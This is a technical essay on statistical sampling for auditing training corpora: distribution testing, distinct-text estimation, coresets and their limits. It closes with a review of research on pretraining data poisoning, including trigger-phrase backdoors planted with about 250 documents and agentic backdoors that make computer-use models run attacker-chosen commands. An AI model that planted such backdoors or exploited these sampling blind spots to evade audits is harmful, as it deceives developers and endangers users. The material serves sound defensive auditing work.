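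This is because the number of collisions does not measure distance. If a corpus has a million equal categories and 5 percent of the documents are moved into one of them, collisions become 2,500 times as common, although the corpus is still within the tolerance. A corpus twice as far from the declaration, with the differences spread thinly over all categories, has only 4 percent more collisions than one with equal categories. The auditor could correct for a single oversized category, but a tolerant test generally has to estimate the distance itself, which depends partly on categories that never appear in the sample.

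### How many categories, and how evenly spread?

One measure of a corpus's diversity is the number of categories it contains, which theorists call the support size. Another is entropy, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the category of a random document. If the categories are websites, entropy is zero when all documents come from one site and about 20 when a million sites contribute equally.

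In *Estimating the Unseen*, Valiant and Valiant (2015) estimate support size and entropy from a sample's "fingerprint", which is the number of categories that appear once, the number that appear twice, and so on. One of their examples has 500 draws from 1,000 equally large categories. On average, 303 categories appear once, 76 appear twice, 13 appear three times and 607 do not appear. Their algorithm looks for a distribution likely to produce the observed fingerprint, then calculates that distribution's support size or entropy.

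If there are at most k categories, the method needs about k/(ε² log k) documents to estimate the entropy to within ε or the number of categories to within εk. In the running example, that is 7.2 million documents. The result for the number of categories holds only if each category makes up at least 1/k of the corpus, since otherwise the sample could miss any number of tiny categories.

The share of the corpus in categories that the sample missed is easier to estimate. An older method, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised while working on German ciphers, estimates it by dividing the number of categories that appear exactly once in the sample by n. In the example this gives 303/500, or 61 percent, which is almost exactly right. An auditor can thus use a small sample to estimate how much of a corpus comes from websites outside the sample, but needs a large one to estimate how many such websites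 there are.

No method can improve on k/log k by more than a constant factor, because very different corpora can produce nearly the same fingerprints. Raskhodnikova, Ron and colleagues had earlier proved a slightly weaker bound in *Strong Lower Bounds for Approximating Distribution Support Size and the Distinct Elements*, using a technique called matching moments. The technique is easiest to follow if each distinct text is treated as a category and its copies as the documents in that category.

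Suppose two corpora each contain N documents. In the first, every text occurs twice, while in the second, half the documents are unique and the other half come in sets of three identical copies. The first corpus has N/2 distinct texts and the second has 2N/3, but both contain N/2 matching pairs of documents, because a set of three contains three pairs. The number of matching pairs in a sample therefore does not help to tell the corpora apart, and the auditor has to look for complete triples. In a corpus the size of Dolma 3, a sample of 152,000 documents contains three matching pairs on average, but it takes a sample of 6.5 million to find three triples in the second corpus.

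The numbers of pairs, triples and larger groups of matching texts depend on the averages of c², c³ and so on, called moments, where c is the number of copies of a text. Raskhodnikova and colleagues construct corpora that have very different numbers of distinct texts but agree on many moments after adjusting for those numbers. They prove that distinguishing a corpus of N texts with at least N/11 distinct texts from one with at most N/100 requires a sample that grows almost in proportion to N.

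### Distinct documents and duplicates

An auditor who wants to count distinct texts may have as many categories as documents. The bound on the sample size is then about N/log N, which for Dolma 3 is 175 million documents, although constants could change that figure considerably. *Sample complexity of the distinct elements problem* (2016) gives a method that comes close to the bound, including when the auditor draws no document twice, as long as the sample is a very small part of the corpus.

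A small random sample misses most duplicate pairs. A sample containing a share p of the corpus includes a given document with probability p and both members of a given pair with probability of about p². A 1 percent sample therefore keeps about one duplicate pair in 10,000.

The auditor can correct for this by dividing the number of matching pairs in the sample by p². If every document in a corpus of 3.87 billion occurred twice, a sample of a million documents would contain about 129 matching pairs, enough to estimate the total number of pairs to within about 17 percent. But as the example with triples showed, the number of pairs doesn't determine how much of the corpus is redundant. The copies of a single page that occurred 62,000 times would make up 0.0016 percent of such a corpus, yet produce as many pairs as duplicating every document. In that case the auditor would at least notice that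 all the matches were copies of the same page.

Charikar and co-authors proved in 2000 that every method of counting distinct values from a small sample fails badly on some data. They measured error as a ratio, so an estimate that is twice or half the true number has an error of 2. Their theorem, which both Suciu, in *Topics in Probabilistic and Statistical Databases*, and Gibbons (2001), in *Distinct Sampling for Highly-Accurate Answers to Distinct Values Queries and Event Reports*, restate, covers any method that examines at most n of N items. For any probability γ greater than e^(−n), there is a data set on which, with probability at least γ, the error is at least

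√((N − n)/(2n) × ln(1/γ)).

For a 1 percent sample and a γ of one half, this is 5.9, so on some corpus the estimate is off by a factor of 5.9 or more at least half the time.

The proof again relies on the difficulty of finding rare items. Suppose one corpus consists entirely of copies of a single page, and another is the same except for 34 unique texts at random positions. A 1 percent sample misses all 34 with probability 0.99^34, or 71 percent, and the auditor must then give the same answer for both corpora. The corpora actually contain 1 and 35 distinct texts, so the best compromise is √35, which is wrong by a factor of 5.9 in either case.

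This theorem alone is weaker than it seems, because a miscount of 34 texts among billions would not matter to an auditor. The matching-moments result is more relevant because its two corpora differ by a large share of N. Additional information does not necessarily help. *From Single to Multiple Attributes* (2026) extends the worst-case argument to combinations of values. It implies that an auditor who knew exactly how many websites and topics a corpus contained could still badly misjudge how many website-topic combinations occur in it.

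Charikar and co-authors also proposed an estimator, GEE, whose error matches their bound up to a constant factor. It counts each text that appears more than once in the sample as one text, and each text that appears exactly once as √(N/n) texts, which is 10 for a 1 percent sample. A text that appears once in such a sample may have many copies in the corpus and should then count as 1, or it may represent about 100 unique texts and should then count as 100. GEE uses 10 as a compromise. On a corpus without duplicates, its estimate is therefore a tenth of the true number of distinct texts.

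Other estimators have also had large errors. Goodman's 1949 formula is right on average if the sample is large enough, but Suciu puts its errors at up to 20,000 percent. *A survey of estimating number of distinct values* (Li, Lei and Wei, 2025) describes an estimator by Shlosser that works best when a few values are very common. Its error was below 20 percent in Shlosser's own experiment with a 10 percent sample, but later tests found typical errors above 200 percent.

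The difficulty largely disappears if software can read the whole corpus once. Gibbons's method samples distinct values, here texts, instead of rows. The program chooses which texts to keep using a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for that text. The sample therefore includes either all copies of a text or none. When the storage is full, the program discards about half the texts it has kept and halves the rate at which it accepts new ones. At the end, it estimates the number of distinct texts in the corpus by taking the number in storage and doubling it once for each time it did this. In Gibbons's experiments the estimates were within 10 percent of the truth, while earlier methods were typically off by 50 to 250 percent.

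A corpus owner could use the same idea to prepare a sample for an auditor by handing over every document whose hash ends in two particular digits. The auditor would receive all the copies of about 1 percent of the distinct texts, and could multiply the number of distinct texts in the sample by 100 to estimate the number in the corpus. This works only if the owner can be trusted to apply the rule. The method finds only exact copies, because changing a single character changes the hash.

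An index of the whole corpus makes the number of distinct texts even easier to estimate. The auditor draws n random documents and looks up the number of copies, c, of each. The sample average of 1/c estimates the number of distinct texts divided by N, because a text's c copies each contribute 1/c and so add 1 to the total over the corpus. In the two corpora above, the true averages are 1/2 and 2/3, which match their fractions of distinct texts. Since 1/c lies between 0 and 1, the margin of error is at most 0.98/√n, so 9,604 lookups are enough for a margin of one percentage point.

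### Reading only part of each document

All these figures count documents and ignore their length, though a book takes much longer to read than a cookie notice. *Testing Distributions of Huge Objects* (Goldreich and Ron, 2022) studies tests that draw random objects but read each one only at a few chosen positions. Its example is a population's DNA, where one would rather check some places in each sequence than read it all.

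The huge object model also changes the measure of distance. Under total variation, two documents that differ by one letter count as no more alike than two with nothing in common. In the huge object model, the distance between two documents is the share of characters that must change to turn one into the other. The distance between two corpora, called the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average share of characters per document that must change to turn one corpus into the other. Changing half the characters in a tenth of the documents therefore moves a corpus by at most 5 percent.

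Suppose a developer generated a corpus by machine and says it contains at most 1,000 different documents, each 6,000 characters long. To test this with an ε of 0.1, the auditor draws 22,000 documents, picks 300 positions at random and reads the characters at those positions in each document drawn. The auditor rejects the claim if this produces more than 1,000 different 300-character strings, so a true claim always passes.

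Suppose that the corpus is 0.1-far from the claim. For any 1,000 or fewer documents the auditor has already set aside, at least 5 percent of the corpus differs from every one of them in at least 5 percent of positions. Otherwise, replacing each document with the most similar of those set aside would make the claim true while changing, on average, less than 10 percent of a document's positions. The auditor therefore finds a new, clearly different document at least once in every 20 draws on average, and 22,000 draws almost certainly yield 1,001 of them. Two such documents agree at all 300 positions with a probability of at most 0.95^300, about one in five million. There are about 500,000 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair looks identical is at most about 10 percent. The auditor has read only a twentieth of the text in the sample.

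For a limit of m different documents, the test needs on the order of m/ε documents and (log m)/ε characters from each. Goldreich and Ron also show how to check whether every document has some property, such as being free of garbled characters. If a corpus is ε-far from having this property throughout, at least a fraction ε/2 of its documents each need at least a fraction ε/2 of their characters changed, so checking a few characters in each of a few documents will reveal the problem. A short trigger phrase in a long document alters too few characters for such a test to detect.

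These tests are also harder to apply to text, because they compare documents position by position. One extra word at the start of a copy shifts everything after it, so the copy looks like a different document. Goldreich and Ron mention that their framework also allows edit distance, which counts insertions and deletions, but their tests do not use it. The method therefore suits fixed-size images better than web pages.

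### Sample sizes compared

The table gives the number of documents needed to answer each question, assuming a million categories and an ε of 0.1 unless otherwise noted. Only the formulas that contain 0.96 include their constants, which are for 95 percent confidence. The other formulas omit them, so they show how the number of documents grows, but their figures could be several times too high or too low. Logarithms are natural.

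| Question about the corpus | Documents needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What share is of one kind, to within ε? | 0.96/ε² | 96, or 9,604 if ε is 0.01 |
| Does the mixture match a declaration? | √k/ε² | 100,000 |
| Does it match, tolerating a distance of ε/2? | √k/ε² + k/(4ε² log k) | 1.9 million |
| Do two corpora have the same mixture? | the larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε² | 215,000 from each |
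| How many categories are there, to within εk, or what is the entropy, to within ε? | k/(ε² log k) | 7.2 million |
| What is the whole mixture? | k/ε² | 100 million |
| How many distinct texts are there, to within a fixed share of N? | N/log N | 175 million for Dolma 3 |
| How many distinct texts are there, to within εN, if an index gives the number of copies? | 0.96/ε² | 96 lookups |
| Are there at most m different documents, reading (log m)/ε characters of each? | m/ε | 10,000 if m is 1,000 |

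## Can a coreset stand in for the corpus in an audit?

So far, every document has had the same chance of entering the auditor's sample. A coreset is a small subset that an algorithm picks more deliberately, weighting each document so that totals over the subset approximate totals over the full corpus. Some coresets stay the same size however large the corpus grows, so tens of thousands of documents could in principle summarise billions. But coresets preserve only particular kinds of totals, and planted documents may contribute almost nothing to those totals.

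### What a coreset preserves

Much of the theory concerns clustering. Software first turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. In k-median clustering, the analyst then looks for k points, called centres, that minimise the cost, which is the sum of the distances from each document to its nearest centre. (In this section, k is the number of centres.) Any choice of centres has a cost, whether the choice is good or bad. A weighted subset of the corpus is a coreset if, for every possible choice C of k centres,

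(1 − ε) × cost(corpus, C) ≤ cost(coreset, C) ≤ (1 + ε) × cost(corpus, C),

where a document with weight w counts w times. Here ε is a relative error in the cost and no longer a share of bad documents.

Because the guarantee holds for every choice of centres, an analyst can search for the best ones using the coreset alone. The best centres for the coreset have a loss on the full corpus of at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the minimum. *The Space Complexity of Approximating Logistic Loss* (Dexter, Drineas and Khanna, 2024) makes the same argument for linear regression and notes that this factor is at most 1 + 3ε when ε is below a third. *On Coresets for Logistic Regression* (Munteanu, Sohler and colleagues, 2018) uses a definition of the same form for a loss that measures how badly a classifier fits its data.

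### Sampling by influence

A common way to build a coreset is sensitivity sampling. The algorithm first gives each document x a score, which is the largest share of the total cost that x can account for under any choice of centres:

score(x) = max over C of cost(x, C) / cost(corpus, C).

Researchers call this score the document's sensitivity. It is unrelated to a detector's sensitivity, which is the share of bad items the detector flags. *Coresets for Scalable Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2016) interprets the score as a measure of redundancy, where a higher score means the rest of the data is less able to replace the point.

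The algorithm then draws n documents at random, with replacement. Each draw picks document x with probability score(x)/S, where S is the sum of all the scores. Each drawn document gets the weight S/(n × score(x)), so documents that were more likely to be drawn count for less. The weights cancel the uneven probabilities and make the estimated cost correct on average for every choice of centres.

Uniform sampling is also correct on average, but a single draw can have a huge effect on its estimate. Here, a drawn document contributes its weight times its own cost, and by the definition of the score this is never more than S/n of the true total. Munteanu and colleagues state a theorem that turns this into a sample size. With probability 1 − δ, the guarantee holds for all choices at once if the number of draws is about

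(S/ε²) × (Δ log S + log(1/δ)),

leaving out a constant. Δ is the VC dimension, which measures how many different ways the costs in the family can split the data into high-cost and low-cost points. The size of the corpus matters only if it affects S or Δ.

### One distant document

Suppose 999,999 of a corpus's million documents have the same embedding and the other one lies at a distance D from them. The auditor wants to summarise the clustering objective for every possible single centre.

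If the centre lies on the crowd, the distant document accounts for the entire cost, so its score is 1. Each of the 999,999 documents in the crowd has its largest share when the centre lies on the distant document and they split the cost equally, so each has a score of 1/999,999. The crowd's scores add up to 1, so S is 2, and half of all draws pick the distant document.

| | 1,000 uniform draws | 1,000 draws by score |
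|---|---|---|
| Chance of including the distant document | 0.1% | almost 100% |
| Weight of each draw of the distant document | 1,000 | 0.002 |
| Weight of each draw from the crowd | 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| Estimated cost with the centre on the crowd (true cost D) | 0 in 99.9% of samples, at least 1,000D in the rest | within about 6% of D in 95% of samples |

The uniform sample is still accurate for most centres. If the centre is a thousandth of the way towards the distant document, the crowd already accounts for 99.9 percent of the cost, so missing that document makes little difference. The uniform sample fails for centres very close to the crowd, which are the best ones. With sampling by score, the 6 percent error bound holds for every centre at once.

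An algorithm has found one document in a million with a few draws, but only because that document was extremely far from the others, which had no spread at all. The result is therefore less promising for an auditor than it looks.

### Documents that look ordinary

When the crowd is spread out, the scores are much more even. Suppose again that there is one centre, and measure distances in units of the average distance from the best centre. If the centre moves t units from the best position, a document that was at distance d is now at most d + t away. The average distance of all N documents is at least 1, because the old centre was the best, and also at least t − 1. The document's share of the total distance is therefore at most (d + t)/N divided by 1 or t − 1, whichever is larger. This bound is greatest when t is 2, so the score is at most (d + 2)/N. These bounds add up to 3 over the whole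 corpus.

An algorithm may use such upper bounds in place of the exact scores. It then draws a document at the average distance from the centre with probability 1/N, as in uniform sampling. A document ten times as far away has probability 4/N, and one at the centre has probability 2/(3N).

If an attacker has planted 250 documents in a corpus of a billion, an auditor needs 12 million uniform draws to find one with 95 percent confidence, by the rule of three. Sampling by score reduces this to 3 million if the planted documents are all ten times as far out as the average document, but increases it to 18 million if the attacker has made them resemble the most typical page in the corpus.

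### The scores require a full pass

Identifying a document that is far from the others requires computing its distance, and a random sample that misses the document provides no evidence that it exists. Coreset algorithms therefore generally read all the data. Munteanu and colleagues point out that computing exact scores is often infeasible and can require nearly solving the original problem, so algorithms use upper bounds instead, which increase S and therefore the sample size. Their basic method still makes two passes over the data.

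So an auditor who can only draw a sample cannot build a coreset with this guarantee, and the owner has to build it instead. Once the owner's software is reading every document, it can also run a detector that needs little compute on each one, which is a more direct way to look for bad documents.

### The guarantee covers only the chosen costs

Sampling scores designed for one family of objective functions may be of little use for another. Munteanu and colleagues compared three ways of sampling data for logistic regression: uniformly, by scores derived from k-means clustering, and by scores designed for logistic regression. A data point with a high k-means score does not necessarily have a high logistic regression score. On three data sets, sampling by the k-means scores sometimes beat uniform sampling when the sample was small but performed much like it when the sample was larger. Sampling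 by the logistic regression scores was more accurate on all three.

Switching to an objective function that measures badness directly, such as the number of documents a particular detector flags, would require running the detector on the entire corpus to compute the scores. If it flags 250 documents, each of them has a score of 1/250 and all the others have a score of 0. Every draw would then return a flagged document, but the auditor would no longer need to sample because the detector would already have checked every document.

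If the auditor does not know what to look for, the family must include a cost for every kind of document that an attacker might have planted. Only one document may contribute to some of these costs, and a coreset that omits it gives a cost of zero, a 100 percent error. If each document in the corpus is the sole contributor to some cost in the family, every score is 1, S equals N, and the only coreset is the whole corpus.

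### Coresets that allow for outliers

Rare documents can also distort clustering, because a few distant points can pull a centre away from most of the others. To limit this, analysts often use a robust objective, which drops the m documents farthest from the chosen centres before adding up the distances. The dropped documents depend on the centres, so a coreset has to work for many different sets of outliers.

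Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Coresets for Robust Clustering*, build such a coreset by first finding nearly optimal centres for the full data. They keep a number of points proportional to m, choosing those farthest from the centres. They divide the remaining points into rings around each centre, sample uniformly from some rings, merge the others into groups, and replace each group with two weighted points. The coreset's size is at most a constant times m, plus a number that depends on k and ε but not on m or the size of the data.

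The method's coresets, with 800 points plus the m outliers, had errors of about 2.5 percent on four data sets of 41,000 to 100,000 points. Clustering algorithms ran roughly 100 times faster on similar coresets than on the full data. Adding the outliers to a plain uniform sample gave no overall improvement, so the gain must have come from how the method summarised the other points. That summary would still be a poor basis for estimating what share of a corpus is German or toxic, because two documents can represent a group of thousands.

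The same paper proves that in the worst case every such coreset needs a number of points proportional to m. The proof uses m + 1 points at positions 0, 1, 2, …, m on a line. Dropping m of them leaves only the one nearest to the centre, so any point can be the one that determines the cost. If the centre is halfway between two neighbouring points, the true cost is 0.5. If the coreset contains neither neighbour, its nearest point is at least 1.5 away, and its cost is too high even with the allowed error. The coreset must therefore contain at least one of every two neighbours, or about half of the points.

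In this example, all but one of the points are outliers. *Coreset for Robust Geometric Median* (Fang, Huang and Yang, 2025) considers the case where outliers are a minority. For a single centre and data with at least four times as many points as outliers, it gives a coreset whose size has an upper bound that does not depend on m, the number of outliers. The construction takes a uniform sample of the m outermost points instead of keeping them all. Some points will then be outliers in the full data but not in the coreset, or the reverse. Each such point changes the cost by at most about 1/m of the total, so the coreset is accurate if there are at most about εm of them, which a uniform sample of fixed size ensures.

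Fang and colleagues' lower bound shows how the two results fit together. A coreset for N points, m of them outliers, may need at least m/(N − m) points, up to a constant factor. When all but one of the points are outliers, the bound equals m, which matches the earlier result. When a quarter are outliers, the bound is only a third of a point, so it has no effect. With several centres, Fang and colleagues need further assumptions: every cluster must have at least 4m points that are not outliers, and none of these may be exceptionally far from its centre. On census data with one centre, their coreset of 1,000 points had an error of 1.2 percent, while the older method needed 2,300 points for a slightly larger error.

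Other researchers have continued to look for the best size that works for all data sets. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Tight Robust Coresets for k-Medians Clustering*, reached a size of about m/ε plus the size needed without outliers, and asked whether the first term could be reduced to m. Huang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Near-Tight Robust Coresets for Clustering in Euclidean Spaces*, settled the matter except for logarithmic factors. For k-median clustering, the worst-case size is m plus the smaller of

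k/ε³ and k^(4/3)/ε² + k × m^(1/3)/ε^(4/3).

The last term depends on both k and m, which disproved the conjecture that a coreset never needs more than m documents plus the size required without outliers. With 100 centres, a 10 percent error and 1,000 outliers, the formula gives about 69,000 documents for a corpus of any size, leaving out constants and logarithms. If 1 percent of Dolma 3 may be outliers, the m term alone is 39 million documents.

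This does not contradict the result that m can disappear. The bound of Huang, Li and Wu has to cover data sets in which nearly all points are outliers, and for the part proportional to m they again use m + 1 points. Their coresets must also preserve the cost for every number of dropped points from 0 to m, while Fang and colleagues fix the number at m. The stricter requirement can force a coreset to keep many outliers even when they are a small minority. Suppose m outliers lie at distances 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 and so on from a crowd, and the centre is on the crowd. As the farthest outliers are dropped one by one, almost all of the cost always comes from the farthest one left. The coreset must therefore contain at least one outlier from nearly every neighbouring pair to give the right cost at every stage.

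### Why clustering can discard what an auditor needs

Dropping most outliers from a coreset helps someone who wants to find the main topics of a corpus, because the summary gets smaller while the topics stay the same and the loss changes by less than ε. But the dropped outliers may be the only documents that matter to an auditor looking for planted ones.

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents in a corpus of a billion, and all of them are among the 10 million outermost documents. With m set to 10 million, the coreset from 2022 keeps all the planted documents, but the auditor must read 10 million documents to be sure of finding one. The newer method replaces the outermost documents with a uniform sample of them. A sample of 10,000 has a 78 percent chance of containing none of the planted documents. It can still be a valid coreset, because 250 documents have almost no effect on the cost.

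The sample of 10,000 has a better chance of including a planted document than one of the same size from the whole corpus, which would miss all 250 of them 99.75 percent of the time. The improvement depends entirely on the assumption that the planted documents are far from the centre, which probably doesn't hold for a backdoor document that consists of an ordinary news article and a short trigger phrase.

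### Logistic regression and the worst case

Auditors may also want a coreset for training or comparing classifiers, such as filters that separate spam from normal pages. Logistic regression is a standard method for this. It describes each document by a list of numbers x, called features, and looks for a list of weights β that puts documents labelled y = 1 on one side and those labelled y = −1 on the other. The cost is

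the sum of ln(1 + exp(−y × (x·β))) over all documents,

which is large when the weights confidently put documents on the wrong side.

Munteanu and colleagues prove that some data sets have no small coreset for this loss function. Even with only two features per document, a coreset may need on the order of N/log N points, whether or not it can include points that are not in the data.

The proof uses a communication game. Alice has a list of N zeros and ones, and Bob wants to know one entry but can only receive a single message from her. Researchers have known since the 1990s that her message must contain on the order of N bits, because she does not know which entry he wants. Alice reserves a position on an arc of a circle for each entry and places a point there if the entry is 1. She gives all the points the same label and sends Bob a coreset of them.

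Bob adds a point with the opposite label just inside the arc, at the position of the entry he wants. If Alice has no point there, a straight line can separate his point from all of hers, and the loss can be made arbitrarily close to zero. If she does, that point and its neighbours surround his, so no line can separate his point from hers and the loss stays above zero. Bob can therefore read the entry from any coreset that approximates the loss to within a finite factor. The message must contain about N bits, and each point takes about log N bits to write down, so the coreset needs about N/log N points. As in the clustering example, any single point can decide the result for some question, so a summary that has to work for every question can't leave out many points.

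### When small coresets for classifiers exist

The same paper rules out such cases by requiring a quantity μ to be small. For any choice of weights, the distances of the misclassified documents from the boundary add up to one total, and those of the correctly classified documents add up to a second. μ is the largest possible ratio of the first total to the second. It is infinite if a line separates the classes exactly. If it is small, the classes overlap too much for any classifier to be almost perfect, so the loss never depends on only a few documents.

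For data with a small μ, Munteanu and colleagues constructed the first coresets provably much smaller than the data. Later work reduced the size to about dμ/ε², where d is the number of features. Dexter and colleagues prove that no compression method, coreset-based or not, can avoid the dependence on μ in the worst case. They also show how to compute μ exactly with linear programming, a standard optimisation method, disproving Munteanu and colleagues' 2018 conjecture that this would be hard.

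Munteanu and colleagues estimated μ at 4.4 for a collection of 350,000 web pages, 61 percent of them spam, and at 35 for a collection of network connections, 20 percent of them in one class. On the network data, the errors of uniform sampling and of the clustering scores stayed above 15 percent, while the new method's errors quickly fell below 4 percent.

μ is very large for rare documents, because it is at least the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one. With 250 planted documents in a billion, that ratio is 4 million. For a classifier with 100 features and an error of 10 percent, dμ/ε² is 40 billion, or 40 times the number of documents in the corpus. The theory guarantees a small coreset for a spam filter, but not for a classifier that has to recognise a few hundred poisoned documents.

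*A Coreset Learning Reality Check* (2023) describes a result that, with enough regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, a uniform sample is a nearly optimal coreset for every data set. The penalty makes up part of the total loss, so no single document can account for nearly all of it. Uniform sampling also did well in that paper's experiments with very weak regularisation, but *Coresets for Classification* (2021) reports that a more refined sampling method often far outperformed it. Which result holds depends on whether a few documents have a large influence on the classifier. Where uniform sampling is good enough, the auditor can simply draw a random sample. But a penalty that limits the influence of every document also limits that of the planted ones, so the success of uniform sampling is no evidence that they are absent.

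### What an auditor can use a coreset for

An auditor can still answer many questions about the corpus's overall structure using a coreset that the owner has built from the full corpus. The auditor can test how well thousands of sets of topic centres fit, without contacting the owner again or processing billions of documents. The 2022 paper by Huang and colleagues shows that combining the coresets of two data sets gives a coreset of both together, so the owner can process each shard separately and add new ones later.

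The auditor then has to trust that the owner built the coreset correctly, but can test it against an independent uniform sample. After receiving the coreset, the auditor chooses some centres at random, calculates their cost on the coreset, and compares it with an estimate from the sample. If distances to the nearest centre typically vary by half their average, a sample of 10,000 documents estimates the cost to within about 1 percent. The owner must not know the centres in advance, because they could easily construct a subset that gives the right cost for a few known centres.

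Checking every possible choice of centres is impractical. The 2022 experiments used 500 random sets of centres and reported the largest error among them. If 500 random sets all pass, the auditor can be 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that at most 0.6 percent of sets chosen in the same way would fail. This limits how common failures are among sets of centres, much as a sample of documents limits how common a property is in the corpus. The coreset could still be wrong for the particular centres someone later cares about.

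The coreset and the uniform sample can disagree even when the coreset is right. In the example with one distant document, a uniform sample almost always gives a cost of zero for a centre on the crowd, while the coreset correctly gives about D. When the coreset's cost is much higher than the sample's, the auditor can find and read the documents that account for the difference. A much lower coreset cost is more suspicious, because a uniform sample seldom overestimates a cost that depends on a few rare documents.

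## How few planted documents are enough, and what does that do to sampling?

The sample size an auditor needs depends on the smallest number of planted documents worth finding. Experiments since 2025 suggest that this number is about 250 for simple backdoors and does not rise as the corpus grows. More complicated backdoors seem to need many more documents, which makes them easier to find by sampling.

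### From a percentage to a count

Early experiments measured the size of an attack as a share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested four attacks that each poisoned 0.1 percent of the data. One was a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appears. The backdoor still worked after further training had taught the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that 0.001 percent was enough for this attack.

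If attackers needed to plant a fixed share of the corpus, sampling would work well at any scale. By the rule of three, 3,000 random documents are enough to find a planted share of 0.1 percent with about 95 percent confidence, and 300,000 are enough for 0.001 percent, however large the corpus is. But Zhang and colleagues trained models of all sizes on the same number of tokens, so a given share always meant the same amount of planted text, and their results could not show whether the share or the amount mattered.

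Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double their original amount of text. They added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions in each of these eight set-ups and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

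The planted documents carried the denial-of-service backdoor. The researchers measured its effect by perplexity, which is high for text that is hard to predict, such as gibberish. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor in any model. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

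The true threshold may be well below 250 documents. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, published curves of the backdoor's strength during training. In these curves, the two largest models began to produce incoherent text after the trigger once they had seen about 100 to 125 planted documents.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution by clean text. They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 planted examples to respond to a trigger more than 80 percent of the time, whether the data set had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to runs with a Llama model implies that this hundredfold increase raises the number needed by only three or four.

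These results come from simple backdoors and fairly small models. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a factor of 43, and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 58 times the size of the largest. One backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, weakened slowly as training continued on clean text, and fine-tuning designed to counteract it almost removed it. The study did not test whether backdoors would survive the full process that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

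Attackers who want to make a model worse in general still seem to need to corrupt a share of the corpus. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on data with different shares of corrupted text. The loss of quality on clean text grew roughly as a power of that share, although the exact relation varied with model size and training length. A small random sample is enough to find corruption on that scale.

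### What the auditor has to read

An auditor who wants a 95 percent chance of finding one of 250 planted documents must read 1.19 percent of the corpus. The table shows how many documents that is for three amounts of training text, assuming 1,000 tokens per document. Souly and colleagues used the first two amounts to train their smallest and largest models. Documents in Dolma 3 average about 1,500 tokens, and at that length the figures for 250 planted documents would be a third lower.

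| Training tokens | Documents in the corpus | Documents to read if 250 are planted | Documents to read if 0.1% are planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 12 million | 143,000 | 3,000 |
| 260 billion | 260 million | 3.1 million | 3,000 |
| 15 trillion | 15 billion | 179 million | 3,000 |

The number of documents an auditor has to read grows in proportion to the size of the corpus, while the attacker still plants 250. At one document a minute, one person would need 26 years to read the sample from the 260-billion-token corpus and about 1,500 years to read the sample from the 15-trillion-token corpus.

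If the auditor's budget is fixed, the chance of finding a planted document falls as the corpus grows. Reading a million documents gives a 62 percent chance in the corpus of 260 billion tokens, but only a 1.7 percent chance in the corpus of 15 trillion.

A cautious auditor would plan for fewer than 250 planted documents. No experiment tested a number between 100 and 250, so the auditor might choose 100, the largest number at which the attack failed. The share of documents the auditor must read then rises to 2.95 percent, or 443 million documents for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The figure of 100 comes from tests of one kind of backdoor, and another kind might need fewer.

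Anthropic nevertheless calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the documents before the defender inspects the corpus and the trained model. Random sampling keeps this advantage, since the attacker cannot know which documents the auditor will draw. But a sample large enough to be likely to include a planted document is still too large for people to read.

### Harder behaviours and larger attacks

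Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a model that operates a computer runs a command the attacker chose. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then gave them a full course of clean training as agents. They counted an attack as successful on a test prompt if the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

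The table gives the success rates after all this training, and the number of documents an auditor would have to read to find an attack of the same size in a corpus of 15 billion. The last row covers only the 4-billion-parameter model. Its count is an estimate based on the planted share, which was 0.1 percent of the training tokens. Its two success rates are for two different triggers.

| Planted documents | Success rate | Documents to read out of 15 billion |
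|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 179 million |
| 2,500 | 0 to 1.4% | 18 million |
| 50,000 | 0.6 to 20.8% | 900,000 |
| about 500,000 | 10.5% or 92.7% | 90,000 |

So 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. It is less clear why they failed here, because Hu and colleagues both chose a harder behaviour and measured it after much more clean training. The results are also noisy. With about 500,000 planted documents and the less effective trigger, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model gave success rates between 3.8 and 20 percent. The researchers made only five runs with 250 documents, and all five failed. If they count as repeats of one experiment, that result is still compatible with an attack that works in up to 45 percent of runs.

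With the more effective trigger and a planted share of 0.1 percent, success rose from 13 percent in the smallest model to 93 percent in the largest. All three models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the number of planted documents was the same for each. The result suggests that larger models are more vulnerable to the same planted documents, but it cannot show whether a larger corpus would require more of them.

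The table shows which attacks an auditor can rule out by sampling. If 900,000 random documents from a corpus of 15 billion are all clean, an attack with 50,000 planted documents is unlikely. The same sample has only a 1.5 percent chance of containing any of 250 planted documents, so a clean result is almost no evidence against a backdoor that only makes the model produce gibberish.

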